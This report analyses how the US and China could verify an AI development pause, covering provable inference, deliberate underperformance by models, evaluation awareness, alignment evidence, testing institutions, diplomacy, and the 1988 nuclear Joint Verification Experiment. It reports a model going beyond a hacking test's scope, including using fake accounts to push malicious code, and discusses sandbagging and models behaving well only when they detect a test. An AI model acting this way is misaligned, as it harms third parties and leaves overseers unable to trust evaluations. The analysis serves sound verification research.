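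In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a provable-inference prototype that Anthropic's researchers built with academic and industry partners. They suggest that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end chip can prove about 110 tokens per second, and a tester can check the proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds. The overhead per chip is about 72 times what running the model normally requires, rising to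 about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

At that speed, a developer could realistically prove a whole test. In the allied agent exercise, each attempt at a hacking task could use up to 2.5 million tokens. Proving one attempt of that length would take a single chip about 6.3 hours, assuming the speed held for long texts and the model was no more demanding than Maverick. Ten such attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks would take one chip about 2,500 hours, or a hundred chips little more than a day. Proving every answer that a large developer gives its customers would be far too expensive, but testers could ask for proofs of a random sample.

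Users still need a reason to trust the FlashProve software itself. Pogorelec notes that its designers used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove its main security properties. But they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. China would have little reason to rely on an American company's program, but Anthropic has published the specification, so Chinese cryptographers could write their own checker.

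Another approach uses secure hardware. Some processors and AI chips can run a model in an encrypted environment and issue a signed statement of what they have loaded. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that anyone relying on this statement must trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the way they manage their keys. Current versions offer limited protection against skilled physical attacks and are generally impractical for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. If a government controls the data centre, the chips' statements are unlikely to be enough.

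Sensors outside the chips could add evidence by measuring power use or other physical signals. They might show that chips were training a model when they should have been answering questions, but they would not identify the model. Rivals might find such coarse measurements more acceptable because they would also expose fewer secrets.

Proof that an answer came from certain weights does not show that those weights belong to the developer's strongest model. A company could commit to a weak model and honestly prove that every answer came from it. If the agreement covered a product on public sale, ordinary customers could request proofs too, and inspectors could check whether those proofs matched the commitment from the test. If the company used a model only internally, there would be no customers to request proofs, and inspectors would have to find the model by accounting for the developer's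 computing power or hearing about it from staff.

### Whether the model is trying

A model can be the one the developer declared and still score below its ability. The developer might have trained it to do badly on certain subjects. The model might also underperform on its own, if it had acquired goals in training that a high score would threaten. A proof of identity would not detect either case.

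Researchers disagree about whether a model would have any reason to hide its ability. Anthropic, in arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage, said that doing badly on general tests would not serve most goals, because a model that seemed unreliable would get less work and fewer chances to do harm. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the overall risk was low but argued that a model might gain by keeping people from noticing high capabilities, or by misleading them about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. An agreement that restricted the most capable models would give such a model another reason to appear weak.

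Anthropic had also argued that its efforts to make Opus 4 more reliable would have made deliberate underperformance very difficult. METR found too little information to support this. If that training had focused on short tasks, for example, the model might still have been able to underperform deliberately on long ones.

Models' ability to detect tests makes the results harder to judge. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception, defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell tests from real use and to adapt behaviour accordingly. A model that had this ability and could deceive might behave well in every test but differently in real use.

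Published counts do not show how often models notice that they are being tested. Testers found a handful of cases in the allied agent exercise, but they could see only what the models wrote. In its 2025 review, METR argued that Opus 4 might be able to do simple reasoning about its goals, or about being in a test, without writing it down. A low count could therefore mean that models seldom notice tests, or that they notice but seldom mention it.

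The British institute and Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026. In a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the institute deliberately allowed internet access during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

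Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and the company disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. The two organizations were on good terms, and both had studied the incident in detail. American and Chinese officials would have to settle the same kind of question with less information and more reason to prefer one answer.

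Testers who have a model's weights can look for hidden ability by training it briefly on similar tasks. A sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the skill. They can also study the model's internal calculations, and Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access to deal with evaluation awareness. Open-weight models already allow it, but for a closed model, a rival would be asking for one of the things its developer protects most carefully.

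The amount of computing power used in training provides a cruder check. For its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic how much it had increased effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, from one model to the next. If a developer had used ten times as much compute on a new model and it scored no better than the last, inspectors would have good reason to ask why. Under a cap on training compute, inspectors might already know how much computing power was used, but they would not know how much the algorithms had improved. A new model can also score worse than expected even when the developer has hidden nothing.

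Testers also need to keep their questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust fully when the evaluators lack this protection. At the workshop in May, a speaker from OpenMined discussed systems that would hide the auditor's tests from the developer and the developer's model from the auditor. These systems would not show whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

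### When a score has consequences

Nobody's permission to resume training depended on a score from the allied tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science said the results of its agent exercise were "not the primary focus". Even when the American and British institutes tested unreleased models, the developers decided whether to release them. If a test had gone wrong, the main consequences would have been some embarrassment and a misleading report.

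*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people see evaluations as cooperative only until the results require developers to do something they dislike. That may be too harsh on the institutes, since findings can help a developer that wants to fix its model. But the allied tests provide no evidence of how developers would behave if a result could stop their work.

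An agreement would also change which scores developers want. In a market, a developer wants its model to look capable, and CAISI found that DeepSeek's own results placed its model closer to the frontier than CAISI's did. If a high score could halt training, the same developer would want its model to look weaker. A national regulator can usually check a company's claims because its interests differ from the company's, but under an international limit, a government and its leading developers might both benefit from a falsely low score.

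The testing state would have the opposite temptation, because it could keep a rival paused by reporting that the rival's model was dangerous. Each side would know this about the other, so each would be suspicious of even an honest finding of danger.

### What an honest test would show about alignment

If the tester was honest, the model was the right one and it performed as well as it could, the result could be good evidence about what the model is able to do. It would be much weaker evidence about alignment, meaning whether the model reliably pursues the aims its developers intended, including when nobody is watching.

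Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. A developer might claim that its model will not act against human control. A test can show that the model did not do so in some staged situations, which is a narrower claim even if every answer was sincere.

A model can pass every trial and still misbehave in use. If it misbehaves in none of n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of misbehaviour is about 3/n. After 43 clean runs, the number in the British test of Mythos 5, that limit is about 7%. After 1,000 clean runs it would be 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million similar tasks. These limits apply only if the trials resemble the situations the model will meet later and the model behaves the same way in both, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.

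Anthropic relies on much more than test scores to try to show that its models are safe enough. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment which the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they make a stronger case if they could fail only for separate reasons. If each independently halved the odds of misalignment, all four would cut the odds to a sixteenth. But several grounds could fail at once if models were good at recognising tests, and Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

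*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on what the report means for security, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. The company also disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also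 thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is a serious problem for an agreement that would let states raise a limit once they had shown that their models were aligned. If a model seems safe mainly because it cannot do very much, the evidence of its safety becomes less reassuring with each increase in capability. States would be relying on that evidence to raise the limit just when it was about to go out of date.

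Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Deeper access might have settled some of their doubts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication.

It might also have left many of them in place. METR later had extensive access to Anthropic for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. A Chinese official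 reading the public version would therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Alignment, which was not the subject of the study, is probably no easier to judge from a company's records.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also cooperated. Many developers evidently will let an outsider examine such risks, but it is harder to decide what the outsider should measure.

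Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an increasingly powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Companies also do not usually make claims about risk that are structured and standard enough to check cleanly.

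Without agreed methods, two honest governments could read the same results differently. A government that wanted to resume training could truthfully say that no test had found misalignment, while one that wanted the pause to continue could truthfully say that the tests were inadequate. Better proofs of model identity would not settle the dispute.

### Deterrence instead of proof

Supporters of verification can reply that this standard is too high. Arms control has long worked without certainty, and an agreement needs only to make cheating costly and likely to be caught. Let g be what a state gains if it cheats undetected, c what it loses if the other side catches it, and q the chance of being caught. Cheating does not pay if

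q > g / (g + c).

If a state would lose three times as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Several imperfect inspections can also make detection likely. Ten independent inspections that each have a 20% chance of exposing a violation would together have an 89% chance of exposing it.

The reply is convincing for model substitution. A developer that swapped models would risk exposure at each random check. Several people would probably have to know about the swap, and staff could disclose it. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. A developer that secretly trained a model to underperform would run some of the same risks, though outside testers would find the underperformance harder to detect than a swap.

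Two things weaken the reply. First, the gain from cheating might be enormous if a state expected advanced AI to give it a lasting military or economic lead. If the gain were nine times the penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 90%. Second, checks are often not independent. A single trick could defeat ten inspections that all use the same method. *AViD Workshop 2026* therefore recommends combining methods that rest on different assumptions and fail in different ways.

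Tests could also produce false alarms. If an honest test had a 5% chance of looking like cheating, an honest state that underwent 20 tests a year would have a 64% chance of at least one false accusation that year. A severe penalty would deter cheating but also make honest states reluctant to join. The two sides would need time to look for a fault together, as the pilot's teams did, before either treated a strange score as a violation.

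Deterrence also depends on cheating being deliberate. If a model hid its abilities from its developer, or behaved well only when it recognised a test, the government responsible for it might sincerely believe its own inaccurate report. The threat of a penalty would give that government a reason to search harder, but searching would help only if it had a method that could find the problem.

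## Who would test for each side, and what the two governments have agreed

A joint test also needs a body on each side to run it, with staff who can test an advanced model, authority to speak for its government, and permission to deal with the other side. The American and British institutes had enough of each for the tests they ran in 2024. As of late 2026, no single body in either the United States or China has all three.

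In both countries, the people who know most about testing models often have little power, and the officials with power often cannot evaluate a model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (mid-2026) calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and argues that it could stall cooperation even when both leaders want to cooperate.

### The American candidates

CAISI is the obvious choice to test for the United States on technical grounds. Asia Society considers it to have more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

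CAISI's stated aims within the Network are also partly political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), released in February, says one of them is to "counter authoritarian influence". NIST also promised that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". NIST presumably had China mainly in mind, so CAISI would probably need new instructions before it could work with Chinese testers as partners.

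The United States took little part in the Network's 2025 exercises, and the new mandate does not fully explain why. The American contribution had already shrunk to some advice on the cybersecurity tests by February, four months before the renaming. CAISI stayed in the Network, however. It hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, and in July 2026 it tested Kimi K3 with the British institute. It seems to prefer shaping common methods and working with one close partner over joining large exercises.

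CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Its position within the government has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Since a past job at an American company was enough to get the director removed, CAISI's staff would want clear political backing before working with a Chinese state laboratory.

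In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. NIST still published the Kimi K3 results in July, so the pause either ended within weeks or did not cover Chinese models.

Other American agencies have knowledge that CAISI lacks. The National Security Agency understands hacking from both the attacker's and the defender's side, and Asia Society expects it to insist on a major role in assessing advanced models. But as an intelligence agency, it would be unlikely to join early talks with China. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

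Some of this work is becoming harder to share. The June executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their models before release. It also classifies the benchmark of hacking ability, so American testers could not show it to their Chinese counterparts.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the authority to negotiate, which the testers lack. He leads the trade negotiations that led to the AI talks, but he has a small staff, and the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy. In October 2026, President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Bessent is a member. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority.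 It may help agencies coordinate, but it does not give CAISI the power to negotiate.

### The Chinese candidates

China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders presented around the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, and its backers include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. The association does not test models itself, though several of its members do.

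The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the strongest candidate among those members. It has tested American and Chinese models for dangerous abilities, and it worked with Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers, to write its risk management framework. But it has no formal authority to negotiate.

The association's other members would bring different problems. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the US Entity List, which would make its participation awkward. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has practical experience of testing and standards. But it answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is also responsible for industrial policy and so has an interest in the success of the companies whose models CAICT might test. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which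 is not a listed member of the association, works under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Asia Society suggests watching whether the institute's head, Zeng Yi, joins the Chinese delegation, as a sign of how seriously Beijing takes the technical side.

The Cyberspace Administration of China has more power over developers than CAISI does. Companies must register generative AI services with it, and developers of large language models must pass security assessments. It mainly regulates online content, data and algorithms, and its director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. American officials would therefore want to know whether a safety test run under its authority measured dangerous abilities or political obedience.

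The two concerns already appear in separate documents, which could make this easier to settle. China's cybersecurity standards committee, working under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control, and grades risks by severity. Asia Society sees it as a natural reference for technical talks.

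Several Chinese ministries have a say, but none combines power with expertise in testing. The Foreign Ministry represents China in international talks but cannot assess a model itself or give orders to the security and industrial ministries. The Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security have strong cyber expertise but would probably prefer to avoid a public role. China's testing institutes do not appear to have the ties to security agencies that would let them test models under classified conditions, as CAISI can.

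| Body | Ability to test models | Authority | Contact with the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The most in the US government | Advises, but cannot block a release | No serious engagement with Chinese safety experts by mid-2026 |
| US Treasury | Small staff with little background in AI | Leads the talks with China | Regular, at the highest level |
| CnAISDA | Only through its members | None formally | Leading figures meet Western experts unofficially |
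| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests models for dangerous abilities | None formally | Through researchers and Concordia AI |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Relies on technical bodies | Clears AI services for public use | Joined the Geneva talks in 2024 |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | None of its own | Represents China, but cannot direct other ministries | Led the Chinese side in Geneva |

Neither government would have to create a new agency before a first exercise. The Treasury could bring CAISI's testers, and the Foreign Ministry could bring staff from the Shanghai AI Laboratory with written permission to take part. That would be enough to compare methods on an open-weight model, but not to check compliance with an agreement, because a developer could ignore a laboratory that had no legal right to its models or records.

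### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments first held official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their experts should meet. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department attended for the United States. The Chinese delegation included officials from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the Cyberspace Administration, the main economic planning agency and a Communist Party foreign affairs office.

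At the meeting, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, such as export controls on chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the talks produced no joint statement or specific project.

Accounts differ on why the talks went no further. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the fact that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society argues that neither side had assigned the talks to institutions with both technical skill and authority over advanced models. The White House's list of participants fits the second explanation better, since China sent agencies that regulate AI, although its Foreign Ministry led. The list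 does not mention the US AI Safety Institute, which was then only a few months old.

Biden and Xi did reach one understanding in 2024, when they affirmed in Lima in November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to test anything or show the other its systems. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither side's restraint depended on the other's. An agreement to pause AI development would be different, because each side would hold back only if the other did too.

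Official talks on AI then lapsed for two years. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and on 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no formal announcement at the time, but Trump and Bessent described the discussions in interviews.

Trump and Bessent differed in emphasis. Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put up guardrails while the two countries were competing, though some would be desirable. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The governments can more easily cooperate against terrorists and criminals than promise to limit their own models, because neither has to admit that its own AI might be the danger.

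Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, but the two sides took about four months. As late as 7 September, Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) quoted a White House official denying that talks were planned for mid-September.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) treats the meeting mainly as economic and trade talks and gives AI a single sentence at the end. Both men could speak for their governments, but neither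 runs an agency that tests models.

The leaders confirmed the plan at their Washington summit later that week. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments issued statements on 26 September announcing a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November. The White House said the purpose of the dialogue was to exchange views on "risks and benefits", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

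The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But in November, China's official English account of the next summit still used "artificial intelligence". The choice of words matters little in itself, but it shows why one government's claim that the other has agreed to something needs the other's confirmation.

The White House fact sheet does not define an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents would help both sides establish facts early in a crisis. Sun also thought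 such a channel would not require strategic trust, because it rests on shared vulnerabilities.

Even an existing channel can fail when someone needs it. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. An AI channel would also leave out private companies, a weakness that the security researcher Manoj Harjani raised with Lim and Kok.

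In July 2026, for example, some 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that developers in many countries use to share models. In such a case, the company that built the agents would probably have the best records of what they did, and the US government would have to learn of the attack before it could warn China. It would then have to decide whether the attack was serious enough to report and how much to reveal about an American company's model. No public rule or agreement dictates either decision.

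Warning is also a much smaller commitment than testing. A government can send an alert without revealing how it tests its models, and the recipient gains no right to examine the model. If the United States told China that a model had escaped its test environment, Chinese officials could protect their networks, but they would still have to trust the American explanation.

### Shenzhen and afterwards

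In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent came closest to promising cooperation on testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was to be part of the dialogue that the leaders would advance at their coming meeting in Shenzhen.

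Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting between leaders whose governments still disagreed about technology.

The two governments' accounts of the result only partly overlap. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would extend the Lima understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer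 China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military decisions. It reports that Xi called for more "communication and coordination" to address AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump gave NBC yet another account of the outcome, saying that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

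Nine days before the meeting, Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices. Neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions it. Officials may have discussed it in private or left it for later. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where trade would be a main subject.

| Subject | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
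| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments announced it |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments announced it, but with no public definition of an incident |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi affirmed it in 2024 |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent announced it; Xinhua's account has only a general call for human control |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump announced them, without any content |
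| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expected it; neither side has announced that it took place |
| Testing a model together | No announced agreement |
| Access to each other's closed or unreleased models | No announced agreement |

An exchange of practices could amount to little more than officials handing each other documents that are already public, such as NIST's guidance on benchmarks and China's governance framework. The allied tests suggest that this would leave important differences undiscovered. Singapore and South Korea got very different results even after agreeing on their tasks and main settings. American and Chinese testers would learn much more by running the same harmless tasks on the same open-weight model and comparing their logs.

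Experts in both countries have proposed steps in this direction. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation and "joint or parallel" exercises that simulate AI emergencies. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to share testing protocols and ways to reduce risk, without either side making its own safety measures conditional on concessions from the other. They think this would build trust before any talk of limits. Their proposal would suit an exercise to align testing methods, but it deliberately leaves out the conditional promises that a pause would require.

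They would also keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, because it has become "politically radioactive" in Washington. Events in 2026 support their judgement. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, which had found previously unknown software flaws. In June, the US government ordered limits on foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in mid-July it still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. The US government could therefore stop an American company from admitting a Chinese tester.

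### Why each government distrusts the other

The American government says it wants to talk in order to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. It also sees its lead over China as protection. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins" and argued that regulation would help China overtake the United States. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that keeping this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. To agree to a pause, Washington would therefore have to believe that stopping was safer than staying ahead.

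On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China called the accusation "groundless". A joint test of a closed American model would give Chinese testers the kind of output that the agencies want to protect.

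China's government says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that would keep China from catching up. It accuses the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for AI development to slow down and supported cooperation with China, but also supported continued limits on China's access to chips. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Beijing could easily see an American proposal for a joint pause as another attempt to preserve the American lead.

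The governments also disagree about where such cooperation should lead. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A narrow technical exercise between the two countries might avoid this dispute, but a permanent inspection body would not.

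Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports an exchange of evaluation methods if it is reciprocal, but says China would not accept being drawn into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". China could raise this objection if CAISI offered its own benchmark guidance as the common standard, even if the guidance were technically sound. Letting each side choose half the tasks would take little effort and might help.

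Reciprocal access is harder to arrange. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a system's safety without access to it, and Asia Society warns that people in Washington may hear this as a request for sensitive technology. Close cooperation between American AI companies and their government also reinforces the belief in Beijing that those companies are part of the national security state. CAISI's access to American developers makes it the best-qualified American tester, but its closeness to them gives China a reason to doubt that it could be a neutral partner.

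## Two cases of rivals testing each other's systems

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. The two governments trusted each other far less than the two companies did, but the companies tested the kind of technology that an AI agreement would cover.

### The dispute over nuclear yields

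The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on nuclear weapons tests in 1974 and another on peaceful nuclear explosions in 1976. Together, the treaties banned underground explosions above 150 kilotons, according to *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*. (A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT.) Neither treaty was in force by 1988, although both governments said they were observing the limit.

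The treaties left verification to seismology. Instruments outside the testing country recorded the shaking from an explosion, and analysts converted its magnitude m into a yield Y with a formula of the form

m = a + b log₁₀ Y.

For large explosions, b is about 0.75, but a depends on the geology. The rock deep beneath the American site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The same bomb therefore produces a magnitude roughly 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan. An analyst who used Nevada's value of a for a Soviet test would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like one of about 290.

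This was a serious problem because the Reagan administration was telling Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, while many seismologists thought the administration had not allowed enough for the geology. Records of a few Soviet explosions of known yield could have settled the matter. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only once it was ratified, and Washington did not want to ratify it without better verification.

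American officials said that seismic estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test might register as anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. From 1983 the administration pressed for a second method, hydrodynamic measurement, in which visitors record the shock wave close to the bomb. It expected this method to reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.3, or a range of 115 to 195 kilotons. Critics replied that seismology could be as accurate once someone had calibrated the Soviet site.

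### How the on-site method worked

The American version of the hydrodynamic method was called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb and sent rapid pulses down it, timing the echo from the far end. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable, and the echoes came back sooner as the cable got shorter. The technicians could use the echo times to work out how far the shock wave had travelled at each moment. The useful part of the record lasted only a few milliseconds.

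A larger explosion pushes the shock wave out faster. In the same rock, an explosion eight times as powerful produces the same pattern at twice the distance and twice the time. During the useful part of the record, the shock wave's radius R grows roughly with the square root of the time t. Together these two facts give

R ∝ Y^(1/6) t^(1/2), and so, at any given moment, Y ∝ R^6.

A 5% error in the distance would therefore change the estimated yield by about 34%, slightly more than the factor of 1.3 allows. The visitors needed to know exactly where the bomb was in relation to their cable and what kind of rock lay between the two, and the host had to disclose both.

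The host did not have to show the visitors the bomb. The main danger to its secrets was that the cable could also pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which carries information about how a weapon works. The host could add electronics to keep the pulse out of the visitors' recorder.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Private scientists had started working together first. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. The Soviet authorities made the scientists switch the stations off during nuclear tests, but the scientists could still study how the local rock carried seismic waves.

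In late 1987, the two governments agreed on an official experiment. Specialists from each side visited the other's test site in January 1988, and the governments signed the detailed terms in Moscow in May. That month, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, called verification a central issue for any test treaty.

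The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both were meant to have yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. At each site the visitors measured the explosion with their own cables and recorders, and the hosts measured it with theirs. Both countries also recorded the explosions at distant seismic stations and exchanged data on earlier tests, which helped them calibrate the seismic method.

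Outside scientists then made their own estimates for the Soviet explosion. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined waves that travelled through the Earth with waves that travelled along its surface, and got 113 kilotons. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used four stations within 750 kilometres and got 118 kilotons. They relied on a type of wave that stays mostly in the Earth's crust and is therefore less affected by deeper rock. The two estimates were within 5% of each other, although the groups used different stations and different waves.

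This agreement drew on years of earlier work. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) describe considerable research on yield estimation since 1974 and analyse explosions at part of the Soviet site going back to 1965. By the time of the experiment, seismologists had many past tests to compare it with.

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol on 1 June 1990, and the 1974 treaty came into force that December. Under the protocol, if one country planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could both measure it with cables at the site and record it at three seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, the other country could send inspectors to examine the geology. The visitors had to bring two identical sets of equipment, so that the host could choose which set they used and examine the other for hidden functions.

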